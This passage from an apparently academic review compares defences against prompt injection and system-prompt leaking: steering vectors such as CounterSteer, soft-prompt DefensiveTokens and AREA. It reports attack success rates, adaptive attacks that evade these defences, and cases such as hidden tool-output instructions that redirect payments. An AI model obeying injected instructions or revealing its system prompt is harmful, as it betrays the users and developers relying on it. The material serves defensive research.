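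Compliance averaged 0.530, but it exceeded 0.65 in six cells and stayed near zero in two. It was near zero when the system asked for JSON and the user for plain English, but reached 0.85 when the requests were swapped. The tense conflict shows the same pattern, with 0.95 in one direction and almost zero in the other. In these two conflicts, the vector seems to favour one kind of output, as a vector for a single instruction would, rather than whatever the system asks for. Only the list and greeting conflicts improved in both directions, so only those two are evidence that the vector gives system instructions precedence.

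The result for tense is also partly suspect, because the verifier counts the future tense as present. One steered reply to a request for budgeting tips passed with the words "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money".

It is unclear whether the vector would work on a new rule, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested it only on the four conflicts used to build its classifiers. When they trained a probe on one category of constraint and used it to predict outcomes in another, its average accuracy was close to guessing, at 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also describes poor transfer to changed prompts as a common weakness. A developer will probably need to build the vector from conflicts over the product's own rules.

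### Why an accurate classifier can steer badly

The direction that separated the two groups best raised compliance only from 0.132 to 0.156. To see how this can happen, suppose that a hidden state has just two coordinates. The numbers are invented:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the group averages | 3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 3 | 0.1 |
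| Gap in standard deviations | 1 | 3 |
| Difference of means | 3 | 0.3 |
| Rescaled direction | 0.33 | 30 |

A classifier using only the first coordinate would be right 69% of the time, and one using only the second would be right 93%. The rescaled direction therefore points almost entirely along the second coordinate. But if later layers mainly use the first coordinate to determine which instruction the model follows, a push along the second changes little. Because the second coordinate hardly varies, the push also moves the state far outside its normal range, which could explain why steering with the rescaled direction caused refusals and repetition.

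A classifier can predict the outcome from a by-product of the decision, but steering requires a direction that later layers use. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the three directions predicted the outcome, although most pairs were nearly perpendicular. The average cosine similarity (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.02 between the difference of means and the rescaled direction, and 0.30 for the closest pair.

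Averaging the four classifiers may have worked because it strengthens what they share. Each one probably mixes a component related to precedence with details of its own conflict, such as the look of JSON. If each had a similarity of 0.5 to a common direction and were otherwise unrelated to the others, their average would have a similarity of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + (1-0.5^2)/4}} \approx 0.76$$

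to that direction. A classifier trained on all the conflicts together did less well than the average, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute to the conflicts with the largest differences dominating its weights.

Their comparison surprisingly omits steering with the difference of means, which is the standard steering vector. They measured only how well it predicts the outcome. The difference of means would be the better choice in the two-coordinate example.

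### Whether a vector adds anything to a system prompt

Developers can already write the rule into the system message, so a vector is useful only if it adds something beyond the written rule. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) tested this for occupational roles such as corporate lawyer, professor and cashier. The paper cites an analysis that found role or identity instructions in over 90% of 1,309 system prompts.

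For each of six roles, the model answers the same 90 questions under a role prompt and under its default prompt. The role vector is the average difference in activations, with extra weight for answers that express the role clearly. To test it, a program adds the vector to each token of the answer after the first. An answer succeeds if a judge model finds it fully in role and coherent. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B over 540 answers:

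| Condition | All questions | In the role's field | Outside its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 9.3% | 18.9% | 7.3% |
| Role vector only | 32.0% | 55.6% | 27.3% |
| Role prompt only | 34.6% | 80.0% | 25.6% |
| Role prompt and vector | 42.4% | 80.0% | 34.9% |

A random vector of the same size gave 11.7%, which is not reliably different from using no role. The role vector therefore does convey the role, but it works no better than the prompt, and far worse on questions within the role's field. Adding it to the prompt at half strength gained 7.8 points, all on questions outside that field. The gain was 5.0 to 7.8 points across the five settings where the combination stayed coherent enough. On Qwen, the share of answers below the coherence threshold rose from 3.1% to 9.8%.

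The gain did not last over 30 turns on Qwen. The combination of vector and prompt started higher than the prompt alone, but declined faster and ended at about the same level. System instructions tend to fade over a conversation, and the effect of the vector alone also faded, even though it acts on every new token. The researchers could not distinguish its rate of decline from the prompt's.

No user in this study contradicts the role, so the results show that a vector can reinforce a system prompt, but not that it helps the model follow that prompt when a user contradicts it.

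On Llama-3.1-8B, the role vectors barely worked. The best setting scored 7.0 points higher than no role and about 20 points lower than the role prompt. Yet the vectors were as consistent as Qwen's, and repeated extractions of the same role always resembled each other more than they resembled another role. This is another case where a direction is easy to identify but adding it to the activations does little to steer the model.

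To check their code, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built a steering vector from the system prompt "Always answer in French". It made Qwen write clean, coherent French in 76.7% of answers. On Llama, it shifted the language but made the answers incoherent at every steering strength.

These failures are puzzling, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered the same Llama model at the same layer. Strength may be part of the reason. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured a typical state at that layer as 8.2 units long, so a push of 7 units is about 85% of that length. They never used more than 50% on Llama in their main tests, because stronger pushes made the answers too incoherent. The contrast also differs, since a role vector compares a prompt with its absence, while the layer-12 vector compares replies that followed the system with replies that followed the user. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues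 suggest a two-sided contrast as one thing to try next on Llama.

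## Steering activations against instructions hidden in tool output

Handling instructions hidden in tool output is a problem of separating instructions from data rather than ranking instructions, because the model has to use the text without obeying it. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of an email that contains the sentence "forward this message to our new address". The model should translate that sentence, and it fails if it either forwards the message or leaves the sentence out. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) counts obeying such text as a failure of security and suppressing it as a failure of fidelity. *SecOPD* (2026), a fine-tuning method, sets a similar standard.

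This makes V-Steer's kind of suppression a poor fit, because it weakens the facts in a span along with the instructions. A developer wants an edit that stops the model from following instructions in the text but leaves the rest of its content intact, and it isn't obvious that instructions and content can be separated this way in a model's hidden states.

### Finding a direction and testing it

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, published in September, looks for one direction per model that carries "treat this text as an instruction". The procedure is:

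1. A program inserts many versions of an instruction into the tool output of otherwise identical episodes. The versions vary in how much authority they claim, their voice, the action they request, and whether the surrounding context permits the document to give instructions. For gpt-oss-20b, 24 samples with 24 framings each gave 576 episodes.
2. The program averages the hidden states over the injected text. It then subtracts the average of all episodes with the same sample, requested action and permission, so that the topic can't leak into the direction.
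3. At each layer, the candidate direction is the difference of means between injections that the model followed and those it resisted.
4. The program ranks the candidates. A good one comes out similar on separate parts of the data (cosine similarity of about 0.70) and predicts obedience at a level of claimed authority absent from the fit (AUC of about 0.65).
5. On new attacked episodes, subtracting the direction must reduce obedience and adding it must increase obedience. The model must also keep acting, because a model that stops calling tools would look secure.
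6. The program refits the surviving direction on more data and searches for a strength that blocks attacks without too much damage.

Most earlier steering work lacks the causal test in step 5. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma-4-31B already obeyed every injection in this test, so only subtracting the direction could show an effect.

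A "prohibition" direction also failed the test. It separated attacks cleanly, but attack success was about 30% with or without steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the same gap between predicting and steering at layer 12.

Role confusion is a cause of successful attacks on only some models. The LessWrong post *steering role confusion* shows that adding a vector pointing from "tool" to "user" at layer 11 raises the user reading at layer 14, which is expected when the layers are only three apart. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that steering along such a role direction also changed attack success, and the final vector includes a small amount of that direction. On Qwen3-30B, the role direction had no effect on attack success, but the direction built from obedience did.

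### The edit

At a few layers, the program replaces the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ of every tool-output token with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{h} - \alpha\sigma\hat{\mathbf{d}}}{\|\mathbf{h} - \alpha\sigma\hat{\mathbf{d}}\|}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction with length 1, $\sigma$ is how much states normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The rescaling keeps the state's original length, so the edit only rotates it.

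In an invented example, each state has two coordinates, the first along the steering direction, and the edit subtracts 3 from that coordinate, then rescales the state to its original length. An injected token at $(3, 4)$ moves to $(0, 4)$ and, after rescaling, to $(0, 5)$. A harmless token at $(0, 5)$ also moves, to about $(-2.6, 4.3)$, because the edit changes ordinary content whether or not it carries the signal.

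The program edits activations only during prefill, at layers 12, 16 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b and layers 4, 28 and 36 of Gemma-4-31B. It never edits system, user or generated tokens, although generated tokens attend to the edited ones. A prompt without tool output therefore produces the same reply as it would without steering. Processing a prompt took 0.181 seconds with steering and 0.182 without.

The developer needs control of the model's internals and must know where each tool result starts and ends, which serving software normally tracks, but doesn't have to find the injection inside the result. The method doesn't edit user messages, so it misses an injection that a user pastes in from a poisoned web page.

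### Results on five models

Russinovich distinguishes tool hijacks, in which the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, from parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the call the user wanted but puts the attacker's content into one of the arguments. The single-turn columns below give the range of attack success across test sets of both kinds. The AgentDojo columns cover 180 multi-step episodes, and utility is the number of tasks completed when there is no attack, relative to the unsteered model.

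| Model | Single-turn, undefended | Single-turn, steered | AgentDojo, undefended | AgentDojo, steered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

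These reductions are large, and the vectors were fitted without the test samples. But the table makes steering look more effective on Llama-3.1-8B than it is. The model's single-turn row covers only tool hijacks and omits parameter manipulation through web pages, which succeeded every time on the undefended model. Russinovich found no usable steering strength against that attack. Llama also solves only about a quarter of the AgentDojo tasks without steering, so its utility could not fall much.

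Russinovich summarizes the utility as 93–100% of baseline. For gpt-oss-20b, that range depends on a grading correction, without which utility was 85.2%. The correction was needed because steering sometimes changed an ordinary space into a special narrow one, which made the benchmark's text checks fail. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder and more open-ended tasks, steering reduced attack success on gpt-oss-20b from 39.3% to 3.1%, with utility at about 90%. GLM-4.5-Air, which lost no utility on AgentDojo, kept only 78.8% on AgentDyn.

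An edit that is too strong or too weak can do harm. On Qwen3-30B, utility starts to drop steeply just above the chosen strength. On one set of parameter attacks against gpt-oss-20b, attack success was 81% with no edit and 92% with a very weak one.

### Reasoning over steered text

To see what the edit does to content, Russinovich wrapped standard test questions in a tool result and ran gpt-oss-20b on them:

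| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The IFEval loss is partly intended, since the instructions were in text that the model is not supposed to obey. The MMLU loss is harder to justify. Accuracy held steady when the correct answer was the first option but fell by 9 to 12 points when it was any other. In some replies the model chose the wrong letter, and in others it quoted the question repeatedly until it hit the length limit. An agent could plausibly make similar errors when comparing several retrieved offers or candidates.

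Steering also made summaries and other composed text somewhat worse. A judge model rated the steered text equivalent to the original 7 to 9 percentage points less often than text the unsteered model had generated a second time.

Most of this loss in utility seems to come from the size of the steering vector. Two random vectors of the same size reduced AgentDojo utility by 22 and 27 points in an early run, compared with 14.5 for the fitted vector. Random vectors also blocked some attacks, but less reliably. On one test set, attack success was 2.6% with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a matched random one. Finding a cleaner direction would therefore probably not preserve much more utility. Using a smaller vector would, but it would also weaken the protection.

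### Attackers who know about the defence

An always-on edit has no detector to fool, but an attacker can still look for wording that the vector doesn't cover. Russinovich ran several adaptive attacks, mostly on gpt-oss-20b:

- A search over 24 framings per sample achieved a tool hijack on 3 of 18 samples. For parameter manipulation it succeeded on 13 of 18, compared with all 18 on the undefended model.
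- An attacker with the exact vector, its strength and the model's gradients achieved a tool hijack in 2 of 52 episodes.
- Of 2,052 replayed attacks that human contestants had used successfully against other models, none worked. Only 128 of them worked on the undefended model, so this is weaker evidence than the total suggests.
- Because the edit preserves length, a token with a longer hidden state rotates less. Text that lengthened the states by a quarter would have restored most parameter attacks, but the best of 14 attempts managed about 1%.

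The broadest test is AutoDojo, which rewrites each injection six times in response to the defended agent's behaviour and also allows comparison with other defences. CachePrune removes the parts of the key-value cache that make retrieved text act as a task. AGRI uses a probe to detect an injection and then writes a warning into the model's reasoning. PIGuard and PromptGuard-2 are separate classifiers that delete suspicious tool messages, and spotlighting puts delimiters around tool output.

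| Defence | AgentDojo attack success, gpt-oss-20b | Utility, gpt-oss-20b | AutoDojo, gpt-oss-20b | AutoDojo, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 88.7% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% | 36.0% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
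| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% | 58.5% | Not tested |

CounterSteer's figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from another run. PIGuard deleted 56% of the harmless tool messages, which shows why attack success means little without utility. CounterSteer has the best balance of low attack success and utility on these two models, and the six rewrites added only 2.8 points to what the starting texts already achieved on gpt-oss-20b. CounterSteer barely helped on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered AutoDojo's success from 37.7% to 30.7%, while CachePrune lowered it to 25.2%.

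All of these comparisons come from the CounterSteer paper, and CachePrune and AGRI had to be reimplemented for them. Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air had no adaptive tests. Nobody has tried longer AutoDojo runs, or text optimized to look harmless along the vector. Attackers with larger budgets have broken many injection defences, so the adaptive figures are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

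### Other edits to untrusted content

CachePrune is the most similar method that edits the cache. It needs only a few examples to find the parts to remove, using an attribution score taken at the first token of the reply. In a simple question-answering test on Llama-3-8B, Russinovich's version reduced attack success from 51% to 1% and lowered answer quality by about 6%. It was much less effective on gpt-oss-20b, possibly because the score is taken at the first token. In the samples used for fitting, replies that followed an injection and replies that resisted one began identically and diverged only 4 to 36 tokens into the model's reasoning, so the score at the first token was zero. V-Steer also chooses its heads from the first token of the reply, so it could well have the same problem with models that reason before they answer, although nobody has tested this.

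Other methods intervene only when they detect signs of an injection. *ICON* (2026) uses a probe on the model's internal states to detect an injection, then corrects the attention of the affected heads. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines a probe with an edit to the hidden states of models that take images, video and audio, where an attacker can hide an instruction in a picture or soundtrack. This approach spares harmless content, but it does nothing against an attack that the probe misses. Russinovich could not measure either method, because ICON's code was not public and an attempt to adapt ARGUS to text gave no valid result.

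For images, *Localize and Neutralize* goes further and deletes tokens. It runs one forward and one backward pass, ranks the tokens by how strongly they affect the hidden states, and zeroes the few with the highest scores. This reduced attack success to near zero and preserved utility. The paper also shows that attribution from output probabilities fails when an attack leaves the predicted token unchanged, which is another reason to distrust scores based on a single output token.

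### Where the decision to obey arises

From the attacks that survived, Russinovich draws a map of three cases:

| Attack | Where the decision arises | What stopped it in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | In the retrieved text, as the model reads it | Steering, for the most part |
| Parameter manipulation | In the model's own reasoning | Only fine-tuning |
| Delegated authority | In permission that the user gave | Nothing inside the model |

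Delegated authority means that the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Obeying the file is then arguably correct, and the hidden states lack most of the signal that the vector removes. This describes 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks survived steering only in these cases. In the other 144, the attack success rate fell from 39% without a defence to zero. Russinovich devised this grouping after seeing the failures, although it depends only on the user's request. The pattern is weaker on Qwen3-30B, where 5 of the 13 surviving attacks occurred without delegated authority.

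For parameter manipulation, probes on the injected text predicted the outcome no better than chance (AUC 0.53), while probes at the point where the model wrote the altered argument scored 0.82 to 0.90. The model typically quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopts it, about 1,300 characters into the reply. By then, the instruction influences the argument through the model's own words, which the edit does not modify.

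Russinovich tried steering at that later point instead, at every step of decoding, but the framing search still succeeded on 11 of 18 samples, down from 13. The late signal may only reflect a choice the model has already made.

The claim that the decision arises in the reasoning goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Editing the retrieved text also cut parameter manipulation from 81% to 1.9% on GLM-4.5-Air, so something in that text clearly matters. The wording of the injections explains part of the difference in steering results. Steering reduced the success of injections that claimed authority by 65–79%, but reduced the success of instructions without that framing by only 34%.

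### Altered arguments

Some attacks contain no instruction. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker adds a false item to it. The agent reads the bill correctly and pays the wrong amount or the wrong person. CounterSteer let 45.8% of the banking attacks through, compared with 85.0% without a defence. A vector that stops text from acting as a command can't help much here, because the false item works as data. The edit is meant to leave data usable, and steering more strongly would only make the agent worse at reading bills.

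The value's origin has to be checked. Russinovich recommends combining steering with a provenance control such as ROPE, which runs outside the model and accepts a value for a protected argument only if it traces back to the user or to a source the user named. The application must then track the origin of every value. Russinovich did not test this combination. If the user names the bill as the source, a false item in it might pass this check too, so a payment would probably still need the user's confirmation.

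## Optimized defensive tokens and soft prompts

CounterSteer edits hidden states at several layers, so a developer needs control of the model's internals to use it. A soft prompt changes only the input, by adding a short series of embeddings trained by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. Defensive tokens are soft prompts that make the model resist prompt injections.

### Embeddings that match no word

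Normally, a token's embedding comes from a fixed table with one vector per vocabulary entry. A soft prompt consists of vectors that are fed directly to the model and needn't match any entry in the table. To train one, a program measures the loss on a batch of examples, computes how each number in the vectors affects that loss, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers it. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) traces this technique to two 2021 methods for efficiently adapting models to new tasks. *Soft Begging* (2024) proposed using soft prompts to protect against prompt injections.

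A program that optimizes a text prompt can't change a word by a small amount, so it has to try out replacements. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses transformers constructed for the proof itself, so it doesn't show that good prompts for real models are hard to find.

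Soft prompts can also do things that no text of the same length can. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, demonstrated this with small networks trained to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a different, unknown bias. The ideal predictor for such data estimates the chance of heads as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

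after $k$ heads in $n$ flips. They then looked for a prefix of six inputs that would prepare the network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. One head in six flips gives an estimate of 0.25, and no heads gives 0.125, so no sequence of six real flips gives 0.20. The estimate is also unstable, because one more head would move it from 0.25 to 0.33. A soft prefix of six vectors brought the network to nearly optimal predictions, while the best of all the real sequences did not. The vectors can put the network into a state that would otherwise take far more evidence to reach.

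Soft prompts have limits too. No prefix properly prepared the network for a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%, although training the weights did. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarizes related work as showing that a soft prompt can succeed only if the new task is fairly close to what the model has already learned. A defensive soft prompt therefore probably depends on the model's existing ability to treat text as data.

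Developers also can't interpret a soft prompt by reading it, so they have to judge it by its effects. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) calls translating a soft prompt into the nearest ordinary tokens a rough diagnostic at best.

### How to train and use DefensiveTokens

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, train five embeddings per model. They borrow the loss and most of the training data from StruQ, a defence that fine-tunes the model's weights:

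1. The program takes 51,000 examples from Cleaned Alpaca, a public set of instructions, some of which come with a text to work on. The undefended model writes a reply to each, and these replies become the training targets. Using the model's own replies preserves its style.
2. It leaves half of the examples unchanged and adds an injection to the other half, in one of two forms. The target remains the reply to the original instruction.
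3. It creates five vectors $t$ of random numbers and places them before the whole input $x$, even before the marker that opens the text.
4. It adjusts only these vectors to make the target reply $y$ more likely, using the loss
$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\log p(y \mid [t; x])$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, this means training 20,480 numbers. One pass through the data takes about an hour on four A100 GPUs.

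The provider adds the vectors to the vocabulary as special tokens and releases them with the model. A developer puts them in front of requests that involve untrusted text and omits them from others. Without them, the model behaves exactly as before, and a server can process both kinds of request in one batch. However, all later tokens can attend to the defensive ones, so a system message's keys and values differ with and without the defensive tokens, and a service that handles both kinds of request would need to store two copies. Each copy would work for every customer, whereas V-Steer needs a separate copy for each steered conversation.

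The training data limits what the tokens can do. Chen and colleagues put the trusted instruction in the system message and the untrusted text in the user message, so training rewards the model for ignoring every instruction in a user message, including legitimate ones. In an ordinary chat, where "answer in French" may be a valid request, the tokens could make the model ignore the user. The experiments don't test this. They address how well the model separates instructions from data, not how it ranks system and user instructions.

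The targets also train the model to skip an injection rather than treat it as content. If the task is to translate an email, for example, the translation will then be incomplete, which attack success rates don't measure.

### Results against manual and optimized attacks

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all open-weight models, on several prompt-injection benchmarks. AlpacaFarm has 208 examples with an injected instruction to print "Hacked", and the score is the highest success rate among three wordings of the injection. SEP has 9,100 examples and TaskTracker has 31,000, each with its own injection. CyberSecEval2 has 55 examples. InjecAgent has about 1,000 cases in which text returned by a tool contains an instruction for an agent to call a malicious tool.

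The optimized attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to build a nonsensical suffix that makes the reply "Hacked" more likely. The attack is adaptive because the attacker knows the defensive embeddings.

They compared the tokens with three text defences. The reminder tells the model not to follow instructions in the data, and the sandwich repeats the task after the data. The third uses TextGrad, a program that has GPT-4o rewrite a defensive prompt over 150 rounds. TextGrad penalizes obeying an injection and rewards replies that are better than the undefended model's. They also compared the tokens with three defences that change the model's weights: StruQ with all weights trained, StruQ with LoRA (which trains small added matrices), and SecAlign with LoRA. The table gives attack success (in %), averaged over the four models. The last column shows how often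 a judge model preferred the model's reply over GPT-4 Turbo's when there was no attack.

| Defence | AlpacaFarm | SEP | TaskTracker | CyberSecEval2 | InjecAgent | AlpacaFarm, GCG | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 79.6 | 27.0 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 95.2 | 29.8 |
| Reminder | 58.5 | 73.6 | 27.2 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 97.9 | 27.4 |
| Sandwich | 68.4 | 64.3 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 12.8 | 99.8 | 29.9 |
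| TextGrad | 52.7 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 69.5 | 21.4 |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 48.8 | 29.7 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 1.5 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
| StruQ, all weights | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 0.6 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 37.4 | 28.7 |

Five optimized tokens defend against manual attacks about as well as training the model's weights does, and they barely change the quality of replies. A second measure of quality, on SEP, fell only from 52.3% to 51.1%. None of the text defences is nearly as secure.

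The tokens' average result on InjecAgent is better than their result on Qwen2.5-7B. They reduced attack success to below 3% on three other models but only from 23.5% to 15.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, where repeating the task did better (11.7%). Training used no tool calls, so agent tasks differ from what the tokens were trained on.

On Llama-3-8B, TextGrad's prompt stopped every manual attack on AlpacaFarm and all but 3.5% on SEP. But its quality score on SEP was 1.1%, compared with 50% for the undefended model, so the prompt had mostly stopped the model from performing its task. On Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, it gave almost no protection on AlpacaFarm or SEP. These results favour embeddings over text, but TextGrad processed only 1,200 examples (150 batches of eight), while the embeddings were trained on 51,000, so a longer search might find better text.

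Optimized attacks are a much bigger problem. They succeeded almost half the time against the tokens, compared with 1.7% for manual attacks on the same benchmark. The rate also depends heavily on the model:

| Model | No defence | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
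| Falcon3-7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

On the Llama models, training the weights protects clearly better than using defensive tokens. On Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, every defence fails often. Even the low attack success rates may be optimistic, because all 208 attacks have the same target word. When *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested GCG on more varied tasks, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against a released StruQ version of Llama-3-8B. DefensiveTokens use the same loss and data recipe as StruQ, so they could well do worse on such tasks too.

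### Number, position and starting values

The number of tokens that a model needs varies. The table shows the success of manual attacks on AlpacaFarm:

| Model | No tokens | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% | 70.2% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 38.9% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

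With 208 examples, 0.5% is a single successful attack, so the differences between the lowest figures mean little. One token is enough for the Llama models but not for the other two. Twenty tokens lowered Falcon3's win rate from 30.7% to 28.3%. Chen and colleagues chose five tokens for all models using the same AlpacaFarm test that appears in the main results, so the other benchmarks are better evidence of how the tokens perform on new material.

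The tokens' position matters even more. Five tokens at the end of Llama-3.1-8B's input stopped every attack but cut the win rate from 29.1% to 5.1%, while placing them at the start left it at 28.5%. In these models, a token can attend only to earlier ones, so tokens at the start can influence how the model processes the whole prompt, while tokens at the end can influence only the reply. This doesn't fully explain why tokens at the end lower the win rate so much. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens at the start can attend to everything after them, which gets the direction of attention backwards.

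The optimized embeddings are also unusually large. Adding up the absolute values of all 4,096 coordinates gives an average of 34 for Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary tokens and 4,332 for the defensive ones, about 127 times as much. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no ordinary tokens could provide a similar defence. But most of the size comes from the starting values. They draw each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so a vector starts at about

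$$4{,}096 \times 0.80 \approx 3{,}270$$

before any training. That is already 96 times the ordinary average, so the comparison says little about what the defence requires.

Large starting values seem to help. With five tokens, attack success was 0.5% from a random start and 2.4% when every vector started as the embedding of a space. With 20 tokens, both versions stopped every attack, but the win rate was 29.0% from the random start and 25.9% from spaces. Starting from a written instruction to obey only the system message gave a win rate of 25.7%. These results contradict the usual advice for soft prompts, which is to start from relevant text.

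Training is also sensitive to the learning rate. With five tokens, a rate ten times lower than the chosen one left attack success at 23.6%. SecAlign's loss, which also penalizes replies to the injection, stopped all attacks but reduced reply quality, especially with one or 20 tokens. Five runs with the chosen settings gave similar results, with attack success on SEP between 1.5% and 4.2%.

### Who can use them, and what independent tests found

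A set of tokens works for only one model because its embeddings are tuned to that model's weights, so a provider would probably have to retrain them for each new version. Developers who run an open-weight model can train their own, but users of a closed model depend on the provider to train the tokens and accept them in requests. Chen and colleagues also exclude attacks by the user, such as attempts to extract confidential data.

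Few independent tests exist. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences against injection, covers eight defences in its main results but not DefensiveTokens. Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina, in *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models*, presented in 2026, trained five tokens for each of three small models on 45,000 medical questions in Portuguese. They then tested injections in five languages while keeping the instruction and question in Portuguese. These are the attack success rates (in %) without and with the tokens:

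| Language of the injection | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 18.4 → 3.9 | 99.6 → 3.5 | 53.6 → 18.5 |
| English | 9.9 → 1.2 | 99.2 → 1.7 | 67.0 → 15.4 |
| Spanish | 4.5 → 0.5 | 44.3 → 0.2 | 61.1 → 26.0 |
| French | 5.7 → 3.3 | 48.2 → 3.4 | 47.3 → 16.3 |
| German | 1.2 → 0.1 | 47.1 → 0.4 | 44.7 → 18.4 |

The protection clearly carries over to other languages. It is much weaker on Phi-4 Mini, which may need more tokens (Falcon3 needed more than one) or a different learning rate. The test was also fairly easy, because training and testing used the same seven types of manual attack and no optimized attacks. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues don't report the quality of the medical answers, so we don't know how much, if at all, the protection reduces it.

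A second test is weaker evidence against the tokens than it appears. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to turn citizens' opinions into a consensus statement and hid an attack in one opinion. Without a defence, the stance on the issue changed in 57.9% of the statements. Fine-tuning the model and adding 20 defensive tokens reduced this only to 46–47%. But a separate detector that deleted the attack in 99.3% of cases still left the rate at 47.7%, so most of the remaining changes can't come from obeying the injection. Using the detector and also training the model to count the opinions explicitly reduced the rate to 20.2%, so much of the problem seems to be miscounting. Because the tokens were combined with fine-tuning, it is also impossible to tell how much they contributed.

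### A soft prompt that strengthens one system rule

Soft prompts can also protect a system message from the user. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to extract the system prompts of 1,200 public applications and succeeded with more than 80%. About half of the applications that leaked had an instruction against revealing the prompt. Their defence, AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring), puts a soft prompt between that instruction and the user's message. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

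- The attention loss is $-\log(A_{\text{def}}/A_{\text{usr}})$, apart from a tiny constant. $A_{\text{def}}$ and $A_{\text{usr}}$ are the average attention per token that the first reply token gives to the defensive instruction and to the user's message in the last layer. This loss uses only harmless questions.
- The behaviour loss rewards the refusal sentence specified in the instruction when the user tries to extract the prompt.
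- The usability loss penalizes changes to the model's replies to harmless questions.

The soft prompt comes after the defensive instruction, so it can't alter that instruction's keys or values, only how later tokens use them. Training needs just 200 harmless questions and 20 attacks.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored each property from 1 to 10. PromptObfuscation replaces the written system prompt with a soft prompt, and SysVec replaces it with a vector in the hidden states.

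| Defence | Leakage | Quality of replies | Consistency with the original application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

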